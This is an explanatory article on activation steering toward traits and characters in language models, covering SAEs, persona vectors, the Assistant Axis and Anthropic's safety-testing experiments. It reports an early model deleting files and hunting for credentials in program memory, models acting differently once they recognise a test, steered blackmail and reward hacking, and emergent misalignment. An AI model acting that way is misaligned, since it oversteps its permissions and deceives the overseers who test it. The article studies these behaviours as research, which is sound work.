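# Whether activation steering toward other characters still works on newer, larger language models

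## How a model is steered toward another character

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside the network while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights, which are the parameters learned in training. The technique became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic put online for 24 hours a version of its Claude model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to most questions. Researchers have since used related methods to make chatbots flatter their users, talk about unethical acts, or stop presenting themselves as AI assistants and speak as someone else.

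Models have changed a lot since 2024, and researchers disagree about how well steering toward other characters still works. Some think it works on recent models, including large commercial ones. Others think it weakens as models grow, because a larger network's behavior is harder to shift and more likely to revert. Another objection is that steering mostly produces caricature, with a few exaggerated mannerisms and no consistent point of view.

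### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates text by predicting one token after another. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. They change with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

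*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model's layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector for each token that passes through every layer. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the contributions of the layers so far. It has perhaps a few hundred dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the network converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

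This additive design makes steering easy. Because layers communicate by adding vectors to a shared sum, an experimenter can add one too, and every later layer will receive it as part of its input. But the added vector may not persist to the final layer. Information stays in the stream unless a layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading a piece of information and writing its negative.

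Steering also depends on the directions having meaning. The usual assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so moving the stream along that direction strengthens the concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built on this hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study behind the bridge demonstration, and found it useful in practice. They also thought it quite plausible that some concepts take more complicated shapes than a single direction. This may not matter much for a bridge, but a single direction seems less likely to capture a character with opinions, a past and a manner of speaking.

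### The assistant as a character

In pre-training, the first stage of building a chat model, a network learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text and becomes a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires modelling people. In their example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and a plausible continuation of the story depends on what each of them wants and knows. The same is true of political speeches and forum arguments, so a base model learns a large repertoire of characters, or personas.

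A base model can already serve as a rough assistant. If the prompt looks like a transcript of a user talking to a helpful "Assistant", the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Post-training then makes this dependable. Developers run the network on many such dialogues and adjust its weights so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful. On this account, a chatbot's user is talking to the assistant persona, a character whose lines the network predicts, and the same network could in principle predict another character's lines.

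Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and this matters for steering. If the assistant is one character among many, steering the model away from it can move the model toward another character. If post-training has built something that no longer works like a character, the same steering may only damage the assistant.

### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a steering vector, meaning a direction to add during generation, is to compare averages. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version for character traits. The experimenter supplies the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a short description. The pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, collects the model's responses to both, and records the activations. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

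v = (average activation when the model shows the trait) − (average activation when it does not)

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of responses have in common. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) therefore uses the same questions for both sets, so that the subject matter cancels out and the manner of answering remains. The study also takes its vector from a model that had learned to misbehave and adds it to another model.

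*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extends this method from traits to whole characters, using 275 roles such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, the researchers wrote five prompts telling the model to play it and combined each with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. A second model judged whether each response expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the responses that did.

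A difference of averages captures anything that consistently separates the two sets, including unintended features. If a model plays villains in an exaggerated way, the "villain" vector will include that exaggeration. Some caricature could therefore enter when the vector is computed, before any steering.

The other common source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second, separate network, which researchers train to break activations down into a large number of features and then rebuild them. Training penalises it both for rebuilding badly and for using many features at once. Once trained, it approximates any activation vector x as

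x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each f is the strength of one feature on the current token, and each d is that feature's fixed direction, which researchers call its decoder direction. Most of the f's are zero at any moment. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of early 2024. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The features come without labels. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, decide what it seems to stand for, and can then use its decoder direction as a steering vector.

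An SAE can find directions that nobody thought to look for, whereas a difference of averages requires choosing a target in advance. Researchers still disagree about which steers better. In a small comparison by Templeton and colleagues, SAE features steered Claude on all seven concepts tried and differences of averages on only two, but they had selected concepts for which the features were known to work and had computed each average from only one or two examples. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) has since reported that SAEs can outperform the simple baselines. Until this is resolved, a failure with one kind of vector is weak evidence that a model resists steering in general.

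### Adding and clamping

With a direction in hand, an experimenter can apply it in more than one way. Addition is the most common:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and a is the steering strength. In a two-dimensional example, h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), so the first number represents the concept. The length of h is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With a strength of half that length, a = 2.5, adding av to h gives (5.5, 4), which increases only the first number.

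Clamping sets the concept to a fixed value instead. If the value is 6, the result is (6, 4), whatever the first number was before. The difference shows when the text changes and the concept is already strong, or absent:

| Stream before steering | Add 2.5 | Clamp at 6 | Raise to at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (5.5, 4) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| (0, 4) | (2.5, 4) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| (8, 4) | (10.5, 4) | (6, 4) | (8, 4) |

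Addition adds the same amount of the concept to every token, so the totals still differ. Clamping sets every token to the same total, which lowers the concept on the last row. The right-hand column shows a one-sided clamp, which acts only when the value falls below a floor. Lu and colleagues use this method and call it activation capping.

In a real model the clamp usually acts on an SAE feature. Templeton and colleagues split the stream into the part the SAE can rebuild and an error term for the rest. They set one feature to the chosen value c in the first part, leave the error term alone, and add the two parts back together. This adds (c − f)·d to the stream, where f is the feature's natural strength on that token and d is its decoder direction. They do this at every token in the user's message and the reply.

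Strength matters as much as direction, but papers measure it in different units. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the highest value that a feature reached on the SAE's training text. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10, and at around ±100 the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* multiplies its raw difference vector by numbers from 1 to 8, so an 8 there is not comparable to an 8 in the Claude study. The measure that is easiest to compare across studies is strength as a share of the typical length of the stream at that layer, as in the toy example. Lu and colleagues scale their vectors this way.

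To get interesting effects in Claude, Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature to values beyond any it reached in ordinary text. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, when several related features would normally rise together. If so, steering puts the network in a state that no real text would produce, and some strange output is to be expected.

The right layer and strength vary from model to model, so experimenters usually search over both. If settings from an older model have no effect on a new one, that is little evidence that the new model can't be steered. Steering also requires access to the model's activations. Outside researchers can steer models whose weights they can download, but for closed models such as Claude, the evidence has to come from the developer or from people the developer gives access to.

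### Topics, traits and characters

Steering experiments have different aims. Topic steering makes a model dwell on a subject. Anthropic reported that when it turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude's advice on how to spend $10 was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Trait steering shifts one disposition and leaves the speaker otherwise unchanged. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum activation, Claude effusively praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

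Character steering makes the model speak as someone else, with a coherent identity and viewpoint. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that it was a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a large-scale language model. They then steered it away from the assistant along what they call the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. The steered model introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience.

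The Alex Carter example shows only that steering can move a model away from the assistant character, which is easier than making it adopt a particular other one. The prompt had already supplied the role, and nobody had computed a vector for a developer of that name. The steering weakened the model's tendency to identify itself as an AI, and the model made up the remaining details.

The categories also overlap. With the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This looks like a new identity, but it may only be a topic strong enough to dominate every sentence, including those in which the model describes itself. To tell the difference, one would have to ask the steered model about something else, such as taxes, and see whether its answer showed a recognisable point of view.

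Results for one kind of steering do not necessarily apply to others. Steering toward a topic can succeed by changing only word choice. Steering toward a trait leaves the speaker's name, knowledge and opinions unchanged, while steering toward a character has to change all of these and keep them consistent. A model that cannot be steered into a convincing Napoleon might still be steered to flatter more. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) sorts 50 target behaviours into categories and keeps persona archetypes, personality traits and public figures separate, so that good results on one cannot hide bad results on another.

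### What counts as working

Steering succeeds only if the intended change appears more often than in the same model without steering, and the text remains fluent and still answers the question. *AxBench* uses a language model to grade each steered response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency, with a separate prompt for each grade. A single combined prompt did not work because the judge model tended not to penalize a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. Fluency needs its own grade because disconnected fragments that touch on both the concept and the question could otherwise score well.

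The benchmark combines the grades c, i and f by their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero in any grade makes the whole score zero. An ordinary average would score failed steering far too high. An unsteered model that answers well but never mentions the concept would get (0 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.3 out of 2.

These grades are rough. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes the benchmark's own check, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the automatic judge's. The judge is about as good as one more human rater, but the humans agreed only moderately, so small differences between methods or models deserve little weight.

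A steered character must also stay the same over several turns, but most steering scores come from single replies, which can mislead. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) ran 20-turn conversations on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with settings tuned on the opening turn, and measured the share of replies that were both on topic and fluent. With the standard method of adding a difference of averages, that share fell from 36% at the start to 10% at the end, as the model began repeating itself in loops. With the study's own method, it fell from 93% to 80%. A written instruction without steering went from 91% to 71%, so some fading is normal in long conversations. With steering, faults can also build up because the model reads its earlier steered replies before writing the next one.

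That experiment used only five targets, all of them topics. It shows that persistence has to be tested separately, but it does not measure whether a character lasts. Counts of repeated text do not measure this either, though they help catch the loops. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks how many sentences in a reply closely resemble earlier ones, over conversations of five to ten turns. These counts rise in any long conversation, so the study also reports them for the unsteered model.

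A better test for characters comes from work on training models to play them. *OSPD* (2026) has a judge read a whole dialogue and score whether the character's values and emotional patterns stay stable, whether its factual claims contradict one another, and whether its style stays consistent. A dialogue passes only if every score is at least 70. Researchers could give a steered model the same test. A model steered toward the developer Alex Carter would pass if its tenth answer still reflected the same career and opinions, and would fail if it had gone back to answering as Qwen with the steering still on.

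## The case that it still works: steering inside Claude and GPT models

Anthropic and OpenAI have steered their own commercial models since 2024. This changed what the models wrote and, in later experiments, what they did as agents on a computer. None of the experiments below tested a character over ten turns. Most concern a single disposition, so they are better evidence for trait steering on large models than for character steering.

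### A bridge as topic and as speaker

The feature behind Golden Gate Claude comes from the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained. They trained it on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The feature's strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The feature also activates on pictures of the bridge, although they trained the SAE only on text, and on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. These results gave them good reason to think the feature represents a concept and not just an English phrase.

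Setting Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation led the model to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a related feature, for transit infrastructure, to five times its maximum had a milder effect, with Claude mentioning a bridge in a reply that would not otherwise have contained one.

The replies from the public version look more like an obsession than a character. According to Anthropic, a user who asked for a love story would get one about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. A user who asked the model what it imagined it looked like would probably be told that it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge. The model speaks as the bridge only in the answer about its appearance. In the love story and the advice to spend $10 on the toll, the bridge is something that cars drive across. A character who was the bridge would presumably stay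 the bridge in every answer.

So this was topic steering, but it is still a hard case because the steering changed the model's answer about what it was. A model that only overused the word "bridge" could have called the bridge its favourite place while still answering as Claude. The target also makes the case harder to settle, because a bridge has no opinions or past for a consistent character to draw on. Later attempts to reproduce the result and Anthropic's 2024 study of side effects both bear on the separate question of whether it was a caricature.

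Clamping a feature can make Claude misjudge code, which is a larger change than making it favor certain subjects or words. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to many kinds of errors in computer code. When they clamped it to a high value on code with no bug, Claude made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

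The same family of SAEs has features for famous people, including Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart. The texts that activate these features are mostly about the person, such as a notice of Thatcher's death or a news item on the search for Earhart's remains. So clamping the Lincoln feature could easily make the model keep bringing up Lincoln, much as the demo kept bringing up the bridge, without ever speaking as him.

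Many people will also have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They estimate that an SAE needs around a billion working features to have one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model may still represent such a concept through a combination of broader features. An experimenter who finds no feature for a minor novelist therefore learns little about whether the model can write as that novelist.

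### A feature for villains' speech

The next result comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model that is fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow harmful task starts to behave badly in unrelated areas too. One explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that the network learned to represent during pre-training.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests this idea on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers trained an SAE on the base model's activations on pre-training text, then looked for features that steered the original model toward misaligned behavior. Feature 10 did so most strongly. To find out what it represented, they looked at the text that activated it most, first in the base model's training documents and then in a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

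In the training documents, the passages that activated the feature most were quotes from morally questionable characters. In the conversations, the feature responded to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), most strongly to those that tried to change the model's understanding of who the assistant was. The researchers also read replies from a model with the feature artificially switched on and found the same pattern. They named it the "toxic persona" feature.

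Steering with the GPT-4o feature is closer to character steering than anything in the bridge demonstration. The Lincoln feature responds mainly to text about a man, whereas the GPT-4o feature responds to things that certain people say and to attempts to replace the speaker. It is still best classed as trait steering, because the quotes come from many characters who share a disposition and a way of talking but no name, history or set of beliefs. A model steered with this feature may sound like a villain, but the feature does not determine which one. The experiment measured misaligned behavior, which does not require the same villain in every reply.

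The SAE learned its features from the base model, before any assistant training, and the feature still worked on the chat model. This is what we would expect if the persona selection model is right.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features in four models with downloadable weights before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering single features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering them the other way in the fine-tuned models returned misalignment to near its original level.

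The 62% is a maximum, so the typical feature had a smaller effect. The second result is in some ways more informative, because steering hard enough to damage a model can make it say harmful things by accident but is unlikely to make a misaligned model behave well again.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the influential features in a million web documents from an open pre-training corpus and repeatedly found stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. This matches what OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o's training data, and it suggests that much of the material for such a persona comes from ordinary fiction and commentary.

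### Suppressing the recognition of tests

By early 2026 Anthropic was steering its new models as part of safety testing before release. It published the results in system cards, which accompany each model and describe how the company tested it. One concern was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than in ordinary use, which would make it look safer than it is.

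The remedy was to find the internal representation of "this is a test", steer against it, and run the tests again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, covers steered versions of its automated audits, in which another model puts the target through many invented scenarios. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model, reported the same kind of experiment on an earlier version of that model. Anthropic built three vectors, each from pairs of prompts that were similar except in one respect: whether an agent realised that someone was testing it, whether anyone was monitoring its output, or whether it behaved differently when unobserved.

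Steering had modest effects on both models. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it made Opus 4.6 somewhat more willing to follow harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and to help with misuse, but had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic likewise saw Mythos Preview cooperate more with harmful instructions, with little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

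These experiments don't fit neatly under topic, trait or character, but trait steering is the nearest category because they change what the model takes its situation to be while the speaker remains Claude. The small effects are hard to interpret. Steering may have removed the model's recognition of the test, which would show that its good behavior mostly did not depend on that recognition, or it may have removed only part of it. Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced how often it mentioned being in a test but had little effect on unspoken awareness, at least on some measures. Noticing something contrived about a request may also be part of how the model spots misuse in real conversations, in which case suppressing it would make the model worse at refusing in any setting.

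### Emotions without a particular speaker

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the most thorough published steering experiment on a large commercial model. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they describe as a frontier model at the time. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who felt that emotion.

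That gave 1,200 stories per emotion. The researchers recorded the residual stream from the fiftieth token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and averaged the results for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average. To remove unrelated variation, they ran the model on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions in which its activations varied, and took those directions out of every emotion vector.

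Several checks suggested that the vectors represent emotions and not just emotional words. In one, a user's message said they had taken Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The activations along the emotion vectors changed with the dose.

They then tested whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. They asked Claude to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used Claude's choices to compute a score for each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The gap between two scores predicts how often Claude picks one activity over the other. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting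 data into tables 1374, and helping with the fraud 583.

Without steering, an activity's Elo score correlated with how strongly it activated certain emotion vectors, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". These correlations could arise even if the emotion representations had no influence on the choice, so the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered only on the words describing the activities in one half. They used a strength of 0.5, meaning half the typical length of the residual stream, and then asked for the choices again.

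Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of winning with an advantage of D points is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If Claude had chosen an activity over some rival half the time, a gain of 212 points would raise that to about 77%, and a loss of 303 points would lower it to about 15%. The researchers repeated the test with 35 emotion vectors. The more strongly an emotion had correlated with preference before steering, the more it shifted preference under steering, with a correlation of 0.85. This correlation is better evidence than the two extreme cases, because an arbitrary disturbance of the network would be unlikely to reproduce the ranking of 35 emotions.

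The test doesn't show whether longer text stays coherent at that strength, because each answer was only a choice between A and B. The researchers also applied the steering to the description of the activity, so they may have changed how Claude understood the option as well as how much it liked it. For example, adding bliss to every word of a description of formatting a spreadsheet might make it seem like a different activity.

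Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the emotion representations changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail, flattered users, and engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading. These results extend the evidence from stated preferences to behavior that matters for safety.

None of it is character steering, because the vectors represent emotions rather than people. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories about different people in different situations, so what was specific to each person mostly disappears and the emotion they shared remains. The same "desperate" vector can then apply to a character in a novel, a user with an eviction notice or Claude itself. The vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that they do not track how any one individual feels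 over time. A desperate assistant may behave much worse than a calm one, but it is still the assistant, with the same name and job.

### What steering did to an agent at work

Five days after the emotion paper, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview, which applies the same methods to a more practical problem. Early versions of the model sometimes took drastic steps to finish a programming task, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete or overwriting a colleague's work. Anthropic's researchers took real sessions from inside the company, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering.

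Anthropic tried a large set of emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features. The persona vectors that worked were "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", which made the model stop and reason more often before acting and take fewer destructive actions. Less intuitively, steering with the "peaceful" and "relaxed" emotion vectors made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering toward frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act straight away and negative ones push it to stop and think, as rumination does in people.

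Sessions without steering showed the same pattern. Positive emotion vectors were more active than usual just before a destructive action, and vectors for careful thinking were less active. The steering effect is therefore less likely to be an artefact of putting the network in an unnatural state.

Another experiment focused on a single session in which a user asked for a signed code change and the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the model explained this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the machine for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. An SAE feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search, so one might expect strengthening it to make the model search harder.

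Moderately strengthening the feature reduced the searching because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the idea of looking in memory no longer came up and the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more common and a larger one made it less common again. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval outweighs the idea at higher strengths.

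The feature clearly had a causal effect, and the refusals appeared well before the strengths at which the text degraded, so the model had not simply broken. But the feature's label poorly predicted what steering with it would do. A study that tested only one strength and looked only for more credential-hunting could have concluded that the model resisted steering. The same could happen with a villain vector if the model's representation of villainy includes strong disapproval of it.

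All of this is trait steering. Anthropic defines its persona vectors as covering both personality traits and character archetypes, but "cautious" and "analytical" are traits. Mythos Preview still acts as a coding assistant when it is steered to be more cautious.

### How far the published evidence reaches

Anthropic ran these experiments on early versions of Mythos Preview, which may not behave exactly like the final version. With that caveat, published steering results cover frontier models (the most capable of their time) up to at least April 2026. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and the evidence on steering them is less direct.

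Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is one example. The first version of its system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, said Anthropic planned a safeguard that would make the model less effective when asked to help develop competing AI models. It would do this without telling the user, through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after an angry reaction, and that users would now see when a safeguard switched them to another model.

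The episode shows that Anthropic considered steering practical enough for a model in public use, where it would have to leave ordinary coding unaffected. It is weaker evidence that steering worked, because the vectors were one option among several and the statement of plans contains no measurements. Anthropic also aimed to limit what the model could do in one field, without changing the model's character.

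For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the published figures concern reading activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal state during its audits and judged that in 43% of them the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Anthropic could estimate the effect by steering against the awareness and comparing the results, as it did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

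The measurements behind the main results show how little of this evidence concerns characters:

| Model | Target of the steering | Kind | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Golden Gate Bridge | Topic, with a change in self-description | Example replies |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | "Toxic persona" | Trait | Misaligned behavior |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Awareness of being in a test | Closest to trait | Audit results |
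| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | Emotions | Closest to trait | Choices between activities, rates of misconduct |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Emotions, caution, risky code | Trait | Destructive actions, refusals |

None of the researchers in these cases tested whether steering could make a frontier model speak as a particular other person and keep that identity, so the lack of such results doesn't mean that attempts failed. The companies steered their models mostly to find out why they misbehave, and making a model play a character convincingly would not have helped with that.

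The evidence that steering works for traits is good, though it probably makes the method look more reliable than it is. Anthropic describes three groups of vectors that reliably affect destructive actions, but it tried a much larger set, so the share of vectors that work on a model like Mythos Preview is unknown. These results also can't show whether steering has become harder as models have grown, because the bridge and emotion experiments measured strength in different units, and each model had different targets and tests. Measuring a trend would require steering a series of models toward the same target, with strength in the same units.

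## The case that it still works: open models that stop being the assistant

Researchers working with open models have studied characters more directly than Anthropic and OpenAI have, though on smaller and weaker models. They began with single traits and moved to the assistant identity in January 2026.

### Persona vectors in small models

Anthropic's persona vectors study of August 2025 used two open chat models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The study focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), but also tested politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. Other groups have since applied its automated method to new traits and models.

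In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used the recipe for seven traits. For each trait, they wrote five instructions to show it and five to show its opposite, and combined them with 20 questions. A judge model graded each response from 0 to 100 on the trait and on coherence, and they kept only responses that scored at least 50 on both. Models don't always follow the instruction, and without this filter, weak examples of the trait would dilute the average. But one of the instructions for "evil" is to give responses "focusing on harming people and causing suffering". That fits a cartoon villain better than most people who do wrong, so the exaggeration here probably starts with the instructions.

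Steering with these vectors changed the small models in the intended way. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) measured how the effect grows with steering strength across 53 traits. They multiplied each raw vector by values from 0.5 to 2.5, added it throughout generation, and had a judge model score the trait from 0 to 100. For 19 everyday traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, the average score in Qwen3-8B rose by about 21 points between no steering and full strength. In gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters, it rose by about 11. Both figures average over all the layers the researchers tried, including those where steering worked poorly, so the best layer would give a larger effect.

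Resistance to steering explains only part of the smaller rise in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if the model already scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is "steerable" if it starts lower and gains at least 10, and "intractable" if it starts low and stays there. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and one intractable. The larger model had 18 steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, not counting "evil". A trait that starts at 95 can't gain 10 points however well the steering works, so the natural traits lower the average rise but are little use for measuring resistance. Measuring it for those traits would require steering against them.

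"Evil" failed in gpt-oss-20b for a different reason. The recipe averages over examples of the model being evil, but the model refused to write any when the word appeared in its instructions. Zeng and colleagues then computed the vector in a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original. This worked, although the original still produced some refusals in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Evidently the model could still be pushed toward evil, and only the collection of examples had failed. This problem will probably be more common in newer models with stricter safety training.

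The same researchers also tried steering with two vectors at once, which matters because any character combines several traits. They tested all 171 pairs of the everyday traits in Qwen3-8B. Some pairs of steerable traits collapsed, meaning that both scores fell more than 20 points below what each trait had reached alone, but no pair that included one of the model's natural traits did. They applied both vectors at full strength, so the total disturbance was larger than in the single-trait tests, and weaker steering might have preserved more pairs. Still, building a character by adding a dozen trait vectors together is likely to cause problems.

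Steering with persona vectors can also reduce a model's general ability. Anthropic measured this in models that had acquired bad traits through harmful fine-tuning. Steering against a trait after fine-tuning reversed the change, but it could also lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait, prevented the change with little or no loss of ability.

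The clearest figures on steering toward a trait concern coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering methods on the persona vectors data and measured how strongly each could express a trait while keeping coherence at 80 out of 100. The standard difference-of-averages method scored 49.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. Those scores fell to 30.2 and 34.8 when the steered text had to be as coherent as text from a model told to show the trait. Under the same condition, the best method scored 76.5 and 61.5. So a good part of the loss in coherence seems to come from the crude way the standard method computes and adds the vector, which could be improved without changing the models.

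### Building the Assistant Axis

A model steered toward sarcasm still speaks as an AI assistant. Lu and colleagues studied what separates the assistant from every other character a model can play, and whether steering along that difference would make a model stop speaking as the assistant. They used Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B.

They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up the list of 275 roles and to write the system prompts. They chose the 240 questions to draw different answers from different characters, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"

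A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, then sorted the 1,200 responses for each role. In "fully role-playing" responses, the speaker never mentions being an AI. In "somewhat role-playing" responses, it still identifies as an AI but has some attributes of the role, like an assistant that talks a bit like a pirate. The researchers dropped the remaining responses, which refused or ignored the role. They averaged the other two groups separately, and only where a role had at least ten responses of that kind, so one role could give two vectors. This left between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

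Each vector is the average of the residual stream over all the words of the kept responses, usually taken from the middle layer. For the assistant, the researchers recorded another 1,200 responses to the same questions, either with no system prompt or with one like "Respond as yourself". The axis is then a difference of averages like the ones used for traits:

Assistant Axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the "fully role-playing" vectors)

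Using only the full role-plays matters, since the "somewhat" responses contain a good deal of the assistant and would have blurred the contrast.

Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, whether or not the network uses it. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the axis with the direction along which the role vectors differ most from one another, which they computed without the default assistant. The two directions were close in all three models, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. These networks therefore seem to distinguish characters mainly by how much they resemble the assistant.

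The researchers also compared the axis with vectors for 240 traits. In Qwen, traits at the assistant end included "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", while those at the other end included "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic". Steering away from the assistant therefore brings in particular traits of its own, which become obvious at high strength.

### The economist from São Paulo

For the steering test, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as researcher, lawyer and debugger. An unsteered model given one of these roles will usually still present itself as an AI, for example as a language model offering legal advice, which leaves room for steering to change its answers. Each role had four new system prompts, and for each prompt the model answered five questions about who it was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model,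 and whether it was role-playing, for a total of 1,000 combinations of prompt and question. The researchers added the axis vector at a middle layer and at every token.

In one test, the system prompt told Qwen that it was an economist, and Qwen was asked where it came from. Without steering, it replied that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab in China had developed it. Steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo, a place whose "pulse beats in sync with the ebb and flow of markets". Steered further, it gave the year 1993 and urged the listener to go out and find the answer, which it called the only way to be free.

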